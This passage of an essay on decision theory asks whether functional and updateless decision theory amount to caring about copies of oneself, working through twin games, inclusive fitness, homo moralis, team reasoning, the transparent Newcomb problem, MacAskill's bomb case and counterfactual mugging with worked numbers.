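Hamilton also described what an individual animal seems to be trying to do. Suppose an animal wants as many offspring as possible for itself, and values its partner's offspring at $r$ times its own. It takes its partner's behaviour as given, as a CDT agent would. Helping then adds $rb - c$ to its utility whatever its partner does, so it helps exactly when selection favours helpers. Biologists call the quantity it maximizes *inclusive fitness*.

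Schwarz proposes changing what agents want, and recommends Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996) for the evolutionary side of this proposal. But in the 2002 paper, which cites that book when discussing correlated encounters, Skyrms changes only the probabilities, not the payoffs.

In *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory*, Martens starts from biology and compares inclusive fitness to CDT. Inclusive fitness counts the offspring that an animal's act causes, both its own and its relatives'. A newer, mathematically equivalent method called direct fitness counts the animal's own offspring, including those that result from its relatives' help. Martens argues that the causal interpretation of direct fitness is ambiguous. The twin game raises a similar question, since an animal's helping may be only a sign that its relatives help too.

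The two descriptions are alternatives, and combining them would count relatedness twice. Suppose an animal valued its sibling's offspring at half its own and also treated its own helping as raising the probability of its sibling's help by 0.5. By the general condition in $r$ and $w$, it would help whenever $b$ exceeded $1.25c$, but selection favours helping a sibling only when $b$ exceeds $2c$.

Hamilton's $r$ is also not quite the same as the $r$ that FDT uses. Selection can favour a gene for helping even if siblings help only because they inherited the same temperament. An FDT agent would leave that shared temperament out of its $r$, just as it would leave out a shared upbringing.

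### When the payoffs don't simply add up

In all these examples, helping costs the helper a fixed amount and gives the partner a fixed amount, so the payoffs are *additive*. The million-dollar game is additive too, which is why $r$ and $w$ were interchangeable there. Skyrms has an example involving clones where they aren't. Each number is the row player's own payoff:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
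|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | 3 | 1 |
| **Defects** | 7 | 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and clones always meet their own type. Cooperators therefore get 3 and defectors get 2, so cooperation spreads. Now suppose that we describe the clones as caring about each other instead. Their relatedness is 1, so we add the partner's full payoff to each entry:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
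|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | 6 | 8 |
| **Defects** | 8 | 4 |

A player with these utilities wants to do the opposite of what her partner does. If we used this table to predict evolution, we would expect a stable mix of cooperators and defectors, which Skyrms says is surely wrong.

The example shows that a selfish FDT agent and a CDT agent who cares fully about her twin can disagree even when the twins are exact. The selfish FDT twins cooperate and get 3 each. The caring CDT twins each want to do what the other doesn't, which is impossible for exact twins. The disagreement disappears if each twin has her own dice. Both pairs can then settle on cooperating two-thirds of the time, which gives each player 3⅓ on average.

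Alan Grafen proposed a different quantity for such games in 1979, and Hines and Maynard Smith adopted it the same year. Write $V(i, j)$ for the payoff to an animal that does $i$ when its partner does $j$. Grafen's quantity is

$$rV(i, i) + (1 - r)V(i, j).$$

This is a weighted average of the animal's payoff if its partner made the same choice and its payoff given its partner's actual choice. For clones, only the first term counts, which correctly makes cooperating worth 3 and defecting 2.

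Okasha and Martens tested both quantities on a helping game in which two helpers who meet get a bonus or a penalty. Animals that maximized Grafen's quantity would always end up where selection leads, but animals that maximized inclusive fitness might not. For example, suppose that helping costs 3 offspring and gives a sibling 4, and that each gets a further 0.8 if both help. Selection removes the helpers because, even when nearly everyone helps, a helper gets only 1.8, while a non-helper, whose sibling helps half the time, gets 2 on average.

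Yet two siblings who valued each other's offspring at half their own would have no reason to stop helping. While both help, each counts 1.8 of its own plus half of its sibling's 1.8, or 2.7. If one stopped, it would count 4 of its own minus half of its sibling's loss of 3, or 2.5. Grafen's quantity is 1.8 for helping and half of 4, or 2, for not helping, so it correctly favors not helping.

Grafen's quantity includes only the animal's own payoffs. So when the two readings of relatedness make different predictions, the one that correctly predicts what evolves gives no weight to the relative's offspring.

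Even when payoffs are additive, evolved behaviour doesn't show that an animal values its relatives' offspring. Okasha and Martens note that adding the same number to every entry in a column of the table doesn't change which act is better. In the additive game, this can turn inclusive fitness into Grafen's quantity, so an animal that pursued either would behave the same way.

They also assume that $r$ stays constant as the population evolves. If $r$ changed, the animal's supposed goal would change too, and they think it would be trivial to say that the animal pursued such a goal. Binmore made a similar complaint about fitting a new utility function to every game.

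### Homo moralis

Two economists, Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, have studied the same formula as something that people might want. In Alger and Weibull (2013), *Homo Moralis*, a player who does $x$ against someone who does $y$ gets a payoff of $\pi(x, y)$, and her utility is

$$u_k(x, y) = (1 - k)\,\pi(x, y) + k\,\pi(x, x).$$

The first term is her actual payoff and the second is what she would get if the other player did as she does. The number $k$ is her *degree of morality*. When $k = 0$ she is selfish. When $k = 1$ she does whatever would be best for her if everyone did it. Alger and Weibull call her *homo kantiensis* in this case, after Kant's rule to act only on a maxim one could will as a universal law.

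In the million-dollar game, her utilities are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **She cooperates** | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000*k* |
| **She defects** | 1,001,000 – 1,000,000*k* | 1,000 |

In both columns, cooperating is better by $1{,}000{,}000k - 1{,}000$. So even if she follows CDT, she cooperates once $k$ exceeds 0.001, the same threshold as for $r$ and $w$. But both terms of her utility function are payoffs to herself, one actual and one hypothetical, so she doesn't care about the other player's money.

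Alger and Weibull use an example they credit to Ariel Rubinstein to show how little this resembles kindness. Two players each choose X or Y. If they choose the same, they get nothing. If they differ, the one who chose X gets 2 and the other gets 1. A visitor arrives in a country where everybody always chooses X. If she is selfish, she chooses Y and gets 1, and the local she meets gets 2. If she is Homo kantiensis, she asks what would be best if everyone did it and chooses between X and Y at random. She then averages only a half and the local only 1, so the locals would rather meet the selfish visitor.

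Alger and Weibull arrived at this utility function by asking which preferences would survive if people acted on their preferences but their evolutionary success depended only on their payoffs. In their model, people from a large population meet in pairs to play a symmetric game. Nobody can see anyone else's preferences or choose a partner. The pairing can still be *assortative*, meaning that people with the same preferences meet more often than they would by chance.

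They measure this by how much more likely a person is to meet someone of a given type if she is of that type herself, in the limit where the other type is very rare. The measure is one half for siblings who each take their values from a randomly chosen parent. It can also be positive for unrelated people. In one example, business students form partnerships, half of them with a classmate. If a new ethics course influences 40 students in a class of 100, the measure is about 0.2.

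Their main theorem is that homo moralis is evolutionarily stable when her degree of morality equals this index, which they write as $\sigma$. To see why, imagine a few mutants who do $y$ among residents who do $x$. A mutant meets another mutant with probability $\sigma$ and a resident otherwise, so on average she gets

$$(1 - \sigma)\,\pi(y, x) + \sigma\,\pi(y, y).$$

This is homo moralis's utility function with $k = \sigma$. The residents' strategy already maximizes it, so no mutant can do better with a different one.

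The theorem applies only if the residents have a single best reply to what they do, and it establishes their stability only against mutants who behave differently. Its second part is that preferences leading to a different unique behaviour are unstable, provided that for any strategy there could be a mutant committed to it. When $\sigma = 0$, the stable preference is selfishness. *Evolution and Kantian morality* (Alger and Weibull, 2016) extends the analysis from pairs to groups of any finite size.

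The same arithmetic describes a selfish FDT agent. Suppose she thinks that with probability $r$ the other player computes exactly what she does, and otherwise plays $y$ regardless. She then expects to get $r\,\pi(x, x) + (1 - r)\,\pi(x, y)$ from playing $x$. Here $r$ is a belief about the other player, and she cares only about her own payoff, whereas $k$ is part of what homo moralis wants.

We can distinguish a selfish FDT agent from a homo moralis by changing what the agent believes. If the other player is an unconnected stranger, the selfish FDT agent has $r = 0$ and defects. A homo moralis with $k = 0.5$ rates cooperation \$499,000 above defection, even if she is sure that the stranger will defect. This makes her hard to distinguish from a CDT agent who cares about the stranger, but the one-sided button separates those two. If she has known all along that only she would have the button,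 nothing the other player does affects her payoff, so she keeps her thousand dollars.

She behaves differently if a coin toss decides who gets the button. Alger and Weibull treat games with unequal roles as if each player chose a strategy before learning her role. A strategy of pressing the button then costs her \$1,000 half the time. If the other player followed the same strategy, she would receive \$1,000,000 the other half, so she presses the button when $k$ exceeds 0.001. An FDT agent who chose a policy before the toss would reason similarly about an exact twin.

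Evolution could make the imitation even closer. Alger and Weibull expect people to have a different degree of morality for each kind of interaction, high within families and low in markets, because assortment differs between them. A person with these preferences would cooperate with her sister and defect against a stranger, much as a selfish FDT agent might. But her degree of morality in each case reflects how people usually come to meet, not what she knows about the other person. If she learned that her sister was deciding by tossing a coin, she would still want to do what would be best if both did it, while the FDT agent would defect and take the extra thousand.

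A model can also treat Kant's question as a method of choosing rather than a preference. *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization* compares players who optimize in a Kantian way with ordinary players, who choose a best reply to what others do. The Kantian players have an advantage as long as they can identify whom they are playing against; otherwise, selection favours the ordinary players.

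### "What should we do?"

The theory of team reasoning treats the team as the decision maker. While each player in ordinary game theory asks "What should I do?", a team reasoner asks "What should we do?", as *Team reasoning and cooperation* (Gold 2014) explains. She works out which combination of actions would best serve the team's goal, then does her part in it. The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed the fullest versions of the theory.

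The stag hunt shows why one might want it. Two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a rabbit. If both hunt the stag, each gets 3 units of meat. A rabbit hunter gets 1 whatever the other does, and someone who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. A hunter should therefore choose the stag if she thinks the other is more than one-third likely to join her. But the other hunter is in the same position, and neither can work out from standard game theory what to expect.

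Making the hunters care about each other doesn't solve this. If each valued the other's meat as much as her own, each would count 6 units when both hunt the stag, 2 when both chase rabbits, and 1 when they do different things. A hunter who expected her partner to chase rabbits would therefore still chase rabbits. Two team reasoners choose the best pair of actions, so both hunt the stag. Selfish FDT agents who are exact twins also hunt the stag, each for her own 3 units.

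Gold says Bacharach proved that the best plan for a team is always an equilibrium between individuals who have each adopted the team's goal, but that such individuals can also have other equilibria that are worse for the team. Twinky and her clone were in a similar position when they cared about each other a fair amount.

In the million-dollar game, the two players together get \$2,000,000 if both cooperate, \$1,001,000 if only one does, and \$2,000 if neither does, so both members of a team that wants the largest total cooperate. They don't have to be twins, but each has to think of the two as a team and know that the other does too. Bacharach thought that people don't choose whether to think this way. The game may prompt it, but a player may instead think about how her partner could double-cross her.

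Team reasoning isn't a version of FDT, because a team has its own goal. If only one member has the button, a team that wants the largest total wants her to press it, but a selfish FDT agent keeps the money. The two approaches also differ in Skyrms's clone game, where one cooperator and one defector get 8 between them and two cooperators get only 6. A team that wanted the largest total would need some way to decide who should defect. Gold's analysis of the prisoner's dilemma excludes games like this by assuming that players prefer mutual cooperation to an even chance of exploiting the other player or being exploited.

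Gold accepts that team reasoning changes the payoffs, but argues that this is part of a more fundamental change in who is acting. We usually replace a player's monetary payoffs with what she really wants, and she still chooses as an individual. In team reasoning, the new payoffs are what she wants as a member of the pair. Gold agrees with Binmore that a player who asks what is best for herself should defect, but rejects the assumption that only individuals can be agents.

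One objection is that a team can't press a button, so each member still needs a reason to do her part. Bacharach replies that if she believes the two of them should carry out a plan, logic requires her to believe that she should do her share. Gold adds that individuals have a similar problem over time. Today's self may have reason to skip what is best for the person's whole life, as with the woman who never gets to the gym. Gold thinks that if this doesn't stop us from treating a person as one agent, it shouldn't stop us from treating a team as one.

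We could imitate team reasoning with a utility function that gives each player 1 if both cooperate and 0 otherwise. A CDT agent with these utilities can never do worse by cooperating than by defecting, so she has a reason to cooperate without thinking about a team. But she is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, and she doesn't care how much money anyone gets.

The same method works for any theory that recommends a definite choice to each player. We assign a utility of 1 to the outcome in which everyone follows the theory and 0 to all the others. For FDT with exact twins, the outcome with utility 1 is mutual cooperation. For CDT with selfish twins, it is mutual defection, so by the same reasoning CDT agents would want everyone to defect. If that is a bad reason to think that CDT includes a preference for mutual defection, then our ability to reproduce FDT's choices by adding a concern for twins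 is an equally bad reason to think that FDT includes that concern.

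## Giving up money or life for another version of yourself

In the twin game, two players who follow FDT both end up richer than two who follow CDT, so neither has to be generous. In other problems, an agent who follows FDT takes the worse option even though she can see exactly what each one will bring her. The LessWrong commenter who suggested treating FDT as a concern for all copies of oneself had these problems in mind, because the agent who chooses seems to lose so that another version of her can gain.

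### Two full boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The first box holds \$1,000. The predictor puts \$1,000,000 in the second if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the \$1,000. As before, the predictor is right 99% of the time. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

Under CDT and EDT, she should take both, because she knows the million is there and can have either \$1,001,000 or \$1,000,000. Under FDT, she should leave the thousand.

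An FDT agent uses what she sees to identify which output she is setting, not to rule out other possibilities. Here the output is what her decision function recommends to someone looking at two full boxes. The prediction depends on the same output, so a different output would also have changed what she was likely to see. As Schwarz describes it, she asks what would happen if taking both boxes were the right choice according to FDT, rather than what would happen if she took both. If she took both, she would get a million and a thousand.

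Let $q$ be the probability that she takes both boxes when she sees that the second one is empty. Her possible results are:

| Her choice on seeing two full boxes | Predictor is right (99%) | Predictor is wrong (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| **One box** | second box full: \$1,000,000 | second box empty: \$1,000 × *q* |
| **Both boxes** | second box empty: \$1,000 × *q* | second box full: \$1,001,000 |

The expected values are therefore

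$$\mathbb{E}(V \mid \text{one box}) = 990{,}000 + 10q$$

$$\mathbb{E}(V \mid \text{both boxes}) = 10{,}010 + 990q.$$

(The paper misprints the 10,010 as "110,00".) An agent who sees an empty box has no reason to leave the \$1,000, so $q$ should be 1. One-boxing is then worth \$990,010 and two-boxing \$11,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is the same problem as Parfit's hitchhiker. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city if she agrees to pay \$1,000 when they arrive. The driver can't enforce the agreement, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Under CDT and EDT, the agent should not pay once she is safely in the city. She can foresee this in the desert, so she can't honestly promise to pay. If being left to die is as bad as losing \$1,000,000, then under FDT the expected value of paying is \$979,010 higher than that of not paying, the same margin as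 for one-boxing above.

Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this may be because refusing to pay betrays someone who saved your life. The choice between boxes is the better test of whether FDT includes concern for others, because an agent who leaves the thousand dollars behind isn't repaying anybody.

They also point out that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold. With it, she couldn't see into the second box, so she would face the ordinary Newcomb problem, take one box and expect \$990,000. Without it, she would see into the box and take both. The predictor will usually have foreseen this, so she would expect only \$11,000. She would therefore pay up to \$979,000 for the blindfold. It makes her agree with FDT by changing what she knows when she chooses, without changing what she wants.

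### The bomb

MacAskill raises the stakes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. If she takes Left and it contains a bomb, she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs \$100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to find out which box she would choose, and put a bomb in Left only if the prediction was Right. The predictor makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. She has left a note explaining that she predicted Right and that the bomb is therefore in Left. The agent has a happy life, is the last person in the universe, and will never face another predictor.

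According to MacAskill, FDT recommends Left, which breaks a rule he thinks any decision theory should obey. Under this rule, which he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, an agent who is certain what each option will bring her should take the one with the highest utility. He expects the objection that nobody should be completely certain of a fact about the world, and he answers that a similar principle would cover someone who is almost certain.

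How bad does death have to be before an FDT agent pays the \$100? Suppose that the predictor's error rate is $\varepsilon$ and that burning to death is as bad for the agent as losing $D$ dollars. If her decision function outputs Left on seeing the bomb, she dies only when the predictor makes a mistake, for an expected loss of $\varepsilon D$. If it outputs Right, she pays \$100 unless the predictor makes a mistake, for an expected loss of $100(1-\varepsilon)$. So she pays when

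$$D > \frac{100(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}.$$

| Predictor's error rate | An FDT agent pays if death is worse than losing |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | \$9,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | \$999,900 |
| 1 in a billion | about \$100 billion |
| 1 in a trillion trillion | about \$100 trillion trillion |

If death is as bad as losing a million dollars, as in the hitchhiker problem, then under FDT she should pay when the predictor is 99% accurate. The only thing that changes between rows is the chance that she would ever have been in this position. The bomb, the note, the price and what will happen to her if she takes Left are the same in every row.

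Most of us accept small risks of dying for small conveniences, such as crossing a road to buy a newspaper, even though burning to death may be worse than losing any sum of money. A risk of one in a trillion trillion is far smaller than those. An agent who could choose her policy before the prediction, and who was willing to take a risk that small to save \$100, would choose Left. MacAskill objects that she is choosing after the prediction, when she is already standing in front of the bomb.

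The calculation assumes that the simulated agent also saw a bomb and a note. MacAskill doesn't specify this, and how well a policy does can depend on it. A commenter on *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* wonders why an FDT agent wouldn't take Left unless she saw evidence of a bomb there. That policy works very well if the simulated agent saw no such evidence. The simulated agent then takes Left, so the predictor almost always leaves that box empty, and in the rare case when there is a bomb, the real agent sees the note and pays \$100 to take Right. But if the simulated agent did see a bomb, the policy makes it take Right, and the real agent almost certainly pays \$100.

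*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, an essay by Elias Schmied, removes the ambiguity by making both boxes transparent and having the predictor predict what the agent would do if she saw a bomb in Left. Right contains a glitter bomb, which would take hours to clean up. A reader of Schmied's newsletter points out that the agent then doesn't have to settle in advance what she would do if she saw no bomb, and can just take the empty box.

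### Valuing every version equally

The commenter's proposal, that an FDT agent values all copies of herself equally, gives the right numbers for the bomb. If a trillion trillion versions of an agent take Left, one burns and each of the others saves \$100. If they all count equally, taking Left is worth it as long as the death is less bad than losing about \$100 trillion trillion, the figure in the table.

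Wei Dai thought such a difference in values seemed to explain why many people find UDT counterintuitive, but denied that it made the dispute mostly verbal. Dai also corrected the claim that UDT requires an agent to value all her copies equally. It only requires her to give each copy a weight that stays the same whatever she observes.

To test the proposal, we can give a CDT agent the values that it attributes to FDT, so that she cares about every possible version of herself as much as she cares about the one in front of the bomb. She still takes Right. The predictor died long ago, so taking Left would kill her without causing any of the trillion trillion other versions to save \$100. To get FDT's answer, she would also have to adopt FDT's account of dependence, on which the prediction depends on her choice.

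Another commenter on the same essay describes a case in which a person is copied and one of the copies must choose between having one scoop of ice cream himself and giving the other copy two. A CDT agent who valued both copies equally would give the ice cream away, because the other copy exists and would get two scoops as a result. Before the copying, even a selfish person would want his future self to do this, since he might turn out to be either copy. A change of values is therefore enough to change a CDT agent's choice in this case, but not in the bomb case.

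The reverse test keeps FDT and leaves out the concern for other versions. The agent in MacAskill's story is the last person in the universe, so each possible outcome contains one person, who has paid \$100, paid nothing or burned to death. The utility function therefore does not add one version's gains to another's losses. The other versions enter the calculation only as possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

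Every theory that maximizes expected utility will give up money in one possible outcome for a gain in another while it is uncertain which will happen. Someone who insures her house and never has a fire has given up money for the benefit of a version of herself whose house burned down. We would normally say that she valued her own money and didn't know what would happen, not that she valued that other homeowner. CDT and FDT both support buying the insurance, but they differ once the agent learns the outcome. A CDT agent then drops the outcomes that she knows didn't happen, while an FDT agent keeps counting them if they depend on the output she is setting. "Valuing all versions equally" describes keeping the old probabilities, which in this problem are part of the decision rule.

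The transparent boxes fit the proposal even less well, because the million goes to agents who see two full boxes and leave the thousand dollars behind. Even if we ignore the money of every version who sees an empty box, one-boxing is still worth \$990,000 in the calculation, and two-boxing only \$10,010. The agent who one-boxes gives up \$1,000 but gets a million, whereas the agent who takes Left gets nothing. FDT reaches its verdict by counting how likely she was to see a full box, which CDT and EDT treat as settled once she has looked.

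The proposal also gets the twin dilemma wrong. Neither twin makes a sacrifice there, and a selfish FDT agent won't press the button if she is the only twin with a button. If FDT included a concern for copies, it would be strange for that concern to extend to versions of her who never existed but not to a living twin who could have had a million dollars.

So Dai was right that the dispute is about more than words. Two agents can agree that burning to death is terrible, that \$100 is a small price, and that nobody else exists, and still take different boxes.

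### "Once you exist"

The blogger omnizoid, whose attack on FDT started the 2023 exchange, objects that once you exist you have no reason to give anything up for other agents who might have existed. Omnizoid's example is people who cut off their own legs. In Heighn's fuller version, someone who can predict almost perfectly what people will do creates only those who will cut off their legs once they exist. These people would most like to exist with legs, but they would rather exist without them than not exist. FDT recommends that they cut off their legs.

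*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, which omnizoid published in 2026 under the name Bentham's Bulldog, gives a version with numbers. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A 99.9% accurate predictor wakes you only if he predicts that, thirty years later, you will painfully cut off your leg for no benefit. You wake up, and thirty years pass. If being awake is worth $W$ and cutting off the leg reduces that value by $C$, the policy of cutting is worth $0.999(W - C)$ and the policy of not cutting is worth $0.001W$. FDT therefore tells you to cut unless $C$ is at least about 99.9% of $W$. The essay argues that, since you are already awake, it makes no sense to lose a leg to make waking more likely.

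Heighn answers that your decision procedure makes the decision twice, once in you and once in the predictor's head while the predictor considers whether to create you. If it decides there to keep the legs, you never exist. omnizoid replies that people make decisions only after they exist, when the chance that they don't exist is zero.

omnizoid is making two objections here. One is that an agent has no reason to care about other members of her reference class, meaning the agents who might have been in her place. This would be damaging if FDT relied on such care, but nobody in the story cuts off a leg for anyone else's sake. The person who loses the leg is the same person who woke up. The other objection is that the act is bad for her and good for no one. That one doesn't depend on what she cares about, and FDT can't answer it by pointing to her values. It is Guaranteed Payoffs again, and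 an FDT agent has to reject the principle.

Heighn argues that "What type of agent do I want to be?" and "What decision should I make?" are the same question. You can only do something by having a decision procedure that does it, which makes you the type of agent who does it. This is true, but it doesn't follow that being that type of agent and doing the act have the same effects. Being the type who cuts off a leg gets you woken up, but actually cutting it off thirty years later does not. Someone who thinks that only the effects of an act can justify it will therefore still see two questions.

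In one of Schwarz's examples, the linked decision belongs to another person. A woman is deciding whether to have children, knowing that it would make her miserable. Her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, she would probably not exist, and she would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends that she have them. Heighn calls the example unfair because it stipulates that the father followed FDT, and so penalizes people for their theory instead of their choice. When omnizoid suggested that she could follow CDT and stay childless, Heighn replied that changing theories wasn't one of her options. Whoever is right, the father isn't a copy of her, and she accepts a miserable life because she wants to exist, not out of concern for him.

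Some defenders of FDT instead reply to omnizoid that the agent can't be sure she is the real one. She may be the predictor's simulation, in which case her choice causally affects what goes into the boxes. *Not Even Wrong* rejects this for two reasons. First, we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so a conscious agent knows she isn't the simulation. Second, a self-interested simulation would care about itself, not about the person outside.

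A commenter replies that if the agent can tell herself apart from the simulation in a way that affects her choice, the simulation is a poor guide to what she will do. He also says that if he were in a simulation, he would want the version of him outside to be happy too. Here he openly appeals to his concern for another version of himself, which he presents as a fact about what he wants. He thinks that FDT, like every other decision rule, becomes "kind of incoherent" for people who are selfish in the narrower sense of caring only about the version of themselves making the choice.

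*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* (2020) examines how different simulation schemes would affect CDT and EDT. According to the post, whether EDT can succeed by precommitting depends on an unclear point about how agents plan for their own future choices. Uncertainty about whether one is the simulation seems to work without depending on that point.

Concern for other versions can affect an agent's choice much more when combined with this uncertainty. Suppose a CDT agent sees two full boxes, thinks she may be a simulation that will end once it has chosen, and cares how much money the real woman outside gets. The simulation always sees two full boxes, and the real woman sees them at most 99% of the time, so the agent should think it at least about 50% likely that she is the simulation. Leaving the thousand raises the real woman's chance of a million from 1% to 99% if the agent is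 the simulation, and costs the agent \$1,000 if she isn't, so she takes one box.

But when the same agent sees the bomb, she doesn't always agree with FDT, which recommends Left whatever she expected to do. If she expects to take Left, the real woman will almost never see a bomb, so the agent can be nearly certain that she is the simulation and that taking Left will keep the real box empty. If she expects to take Right, the real woman will nearly always see a bomb too. The agent then has about an even chance of being the real one, and she won't risk burning to death to save someone \$100. Either way, she does what she expected to do, as Twinky and her clone did when they cared about each other a fair amount.

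### Keeping faith with an earlier self

Schmied's essay tries to make FDT's verdicts less strange by appealing to a past self who really existed. Suppose a near-perfect predictor knows something embarrassing about you and would threaten to reveal it only if he predicted you would pay him \$100. Everybody agrees that you should bind yourself in advance not to pay, if you can. You can't foresee every situation like this, so Schmied proposes making one general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand.

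People who make this commitment pay the driver and take Left, as FDT recommends. But they needn't believe that their choices change the past, or even that taking Left is rational. Schmied distinguishes decision theory, which is about which choices are rational, from "commitment theory", which is about how we should force our future selves to be irrational. In Schmied's retelling of the bomb story, the man cries, paces, and reaches for Right, but he can't bring himself to betray his past self, so he takes Left and dies.

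In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai argued that we shouldn't concede that we ought to make our future selves irrational until we have ruled out a more elegant account of rationality, on which we should do what is rational at all times. Schmied agreed that such an account might exist. The essay says that Schmied prefers a different framing and that this one ultimately fails because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions.

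Discussing Newcomb's problem elsewhere, Schwarz uses "commitment" for what philosophers call *binding*. On this account, an agent who binds herself turns her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan and no longer decides anything based on what she knows and wants at the time. If the man in front of the bomb has bound himself in this sense, we can't infer anything about his values at that moment from his taking Left, since he isn't choosing.

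Schmied's man seems to be choosing, though. He says he would hate himself if he took Right. In that case, loyalty to his past self is one of the things he wants, and his utility function should include it. A CDT agent who felt this way would leave the \$1,000 in the transparent box if betraying her past self was worse for her than losing the money. To take Left, she would have to find the betrayal worse than burning to death, whereas a selfish FDT agent takes Left without any such feeling.

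These are different motives, and an observer could tell them apart. Suppose a woman decided last night to get up at six, for no special reason, and no predictor was involved. If she values loyalty to her past self in general, she has some reason to get up. If she is a selfish FDT agent who would now rather sleep, and nothing else she wants depends on her getting up, she stays in bed. Schmied could reply that the loyalty covers only commitments it would have been good to make, but that loyalty would then amount to a desire to do what FDT recommends.

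As with the pill that made a player care about her copy, a CDT agent has no reason to make the commitment for the sake of predictions already made. Schmied thinks this hardly matters for human beings, because nobody has predicted our earlier selves in enough detail. But it matters in the bomb story if the predictor, who died last year, simulated the agent's entire life, including a commitment she would make this morning. Making the commitment can't causally affect whether there is a bomb in Left, so by CDT's standard it exposes her to a horrible death for nothing. Under FDT, she should still take Left.

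## Copies who must work out which one is "me"

FDT's equation requires a utility for each complete outcome. In the twin game, a complete outcome specifies what both players get, such as \$1,001,000 for one and nothing for the other. If an agent values only her own money, we can't assign that outcome a utility without also specifying which player she is.

A utility function of this kind is *indexical*. It refers to "me" or "here", so two exact copies can want different outcomes. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, gives the example of two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but want different things if they live in different countries. If we replace "my country" with each country's name, they no longer have the same belief.

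In the twin game, the missing information makes no difference, because exact twins always get the same amount, whichever of them is "me". An FDT agent programmed for this game could count the money in one account, the other, or the average of the two, and the figure would be the same. The one-sided button did give the twins unequal amounts, but both had always known who would have it. The missing information becomes a problem when copies get different amounts and at first don't know which copy they are.

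### Two rooms

Suppose someone makes an exact copy of a woman while she sleeps. One of the two wakes up in room 1 and the other in room 2. The rooms look alike, and neither woman can tell whether she is the original. Each then sees her room number. Only the woman in room 1 has a decision to make. She can pay \$100, and if she does, the woman in room 2 receives \$10,000.

Before they see the numbers, each thinks she is equally likely to be in either room. In her own money, a policy of paying is then worth

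$$0.5 \times (-100) + 0.5 \times 10{,}000 = 4{,}950.$$

Once the woman in room 1 has seen her number, she knows that paying will cost her \$100 and bring her nothing. The value of paying therefore depends on whose money counts and on when we work it out:

| Whose money counts | Value of paying, before the number | Value of paying, after seeing "1" |
|---|---|---|
| The woman in room 1 | –\$100 | –\$100 |
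| The woman in room 2 | \$10,000 | \$10,000 |
| Both, added up | \$9,900 | \$9,900 |
| Both, averaged | \$4,950 | \$4,950 |
| "Me" | \$4,950 | –\$100 |

In every row but the last, the utility function identifies the people who count without using the word "me", so seeing the room number changes nothing and CDT, EDT and FDT all give the same advice. In the last row, the advice depends on the decision theory. A CDT or EDT agent takes her room number into account and keeps the \$100. An FDT or UDT agent picks the policy that looked best before she saw the number. She pays if "my money" still means the money of whichever woman she might have turned out to be.

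This payment is harder to explain by self-interest than anything FDT recommended to the twins, who each got a million dollars by cooperating. A woman who knows that she is in room 1 gives up \$100, and another living person gets \$10,000, whereas in the bomb case nobody else existed. Someone who valued the average of the two women's money would do exactly the same.

We can tell those two agents apart by changing what she believed at the start. Suppose she thought that she would be in room 2 with probability $p$. For a selfish agent, the policy of paying was then worth

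$$10{,}000p - 100(1-p),$$

which is positive when $p$ is above about 0.0099. If she had always known that she would be in room 1, perhaps because the original never leaves that room, $p$ is zero and she keeps the money. An agent who valued the average would still pay. The selfish agent's apparent concern depends on her earlier uncertainty and has nothing to do with how much good the money does the other woman.

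But this reply assumes that $p$ is a belief, which is open to doubt. Both women will remember having been the woman who went to sleep, so it isn't obvious that there was a fact about which of them she would be. If there was no such fact, $p$ looks less like a belief and more like a measure of how much each of her successors matters to her. It would then be part of her values, and the view that FDT agents care about their copies would be partly true in this case.

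### Counterfactual mugging

The numbers come from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), a puzzle with only one person in it. A perfectly honest predictor called Omega has tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and now asks you for \$100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you \$10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You will never meet Omega again. A policy of paying had an expected value of \$4,950 before the toss, but following it now would cost you \$100.

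CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay, although LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that both would see the value of agreeing if Omega asked them beforehand. UDT agents pay, which violates MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs principle.

The "other version" who profits is the agent herself in an outcome that didn't happen. No-mega, a character from the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, helps to show that fondness for this version isn't what makes a UDT agent pay. No-mega gives \$10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose you were going to meet No-mega with probability $s$ and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega was worth $4{,}950(1-s)$ and a policy of refusing was worth $10{,}000s$, so you should pay only if $s$ is below about 0.33. An agent with $s$ below that figure pays and one with $s$ above it refuses, even if both feel the same about the version of themselves who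 sees heads.

UDT first appeared in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), which models the mugging as a short computer program. The program has a variable for the AI's bank balance, which starts at \$100, and it runs once for each side of the coin. If the AI's decision function returns "give \$100", the balance ends at \$0 in one run and \$10,100 in the other, for an average of \$5,050. If the function returns a refusal, the balance stays at \$100 in both. The AI looks for the output that makes the two runs, taken together, go best according to its utility function, and it never works out how likely it is to be in the losing run.

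That program contains one balance, so the programmer doesn't have to explain what "mine" means. A program for the two rooms would need two balances, and someone would have to tell the AI whether to maximize one, the other, the sum, or something else. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011), a more formal statement of the theory, lists the utility function among the things one must specify to have a UDT algorithm.

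### How to build a selfish agent

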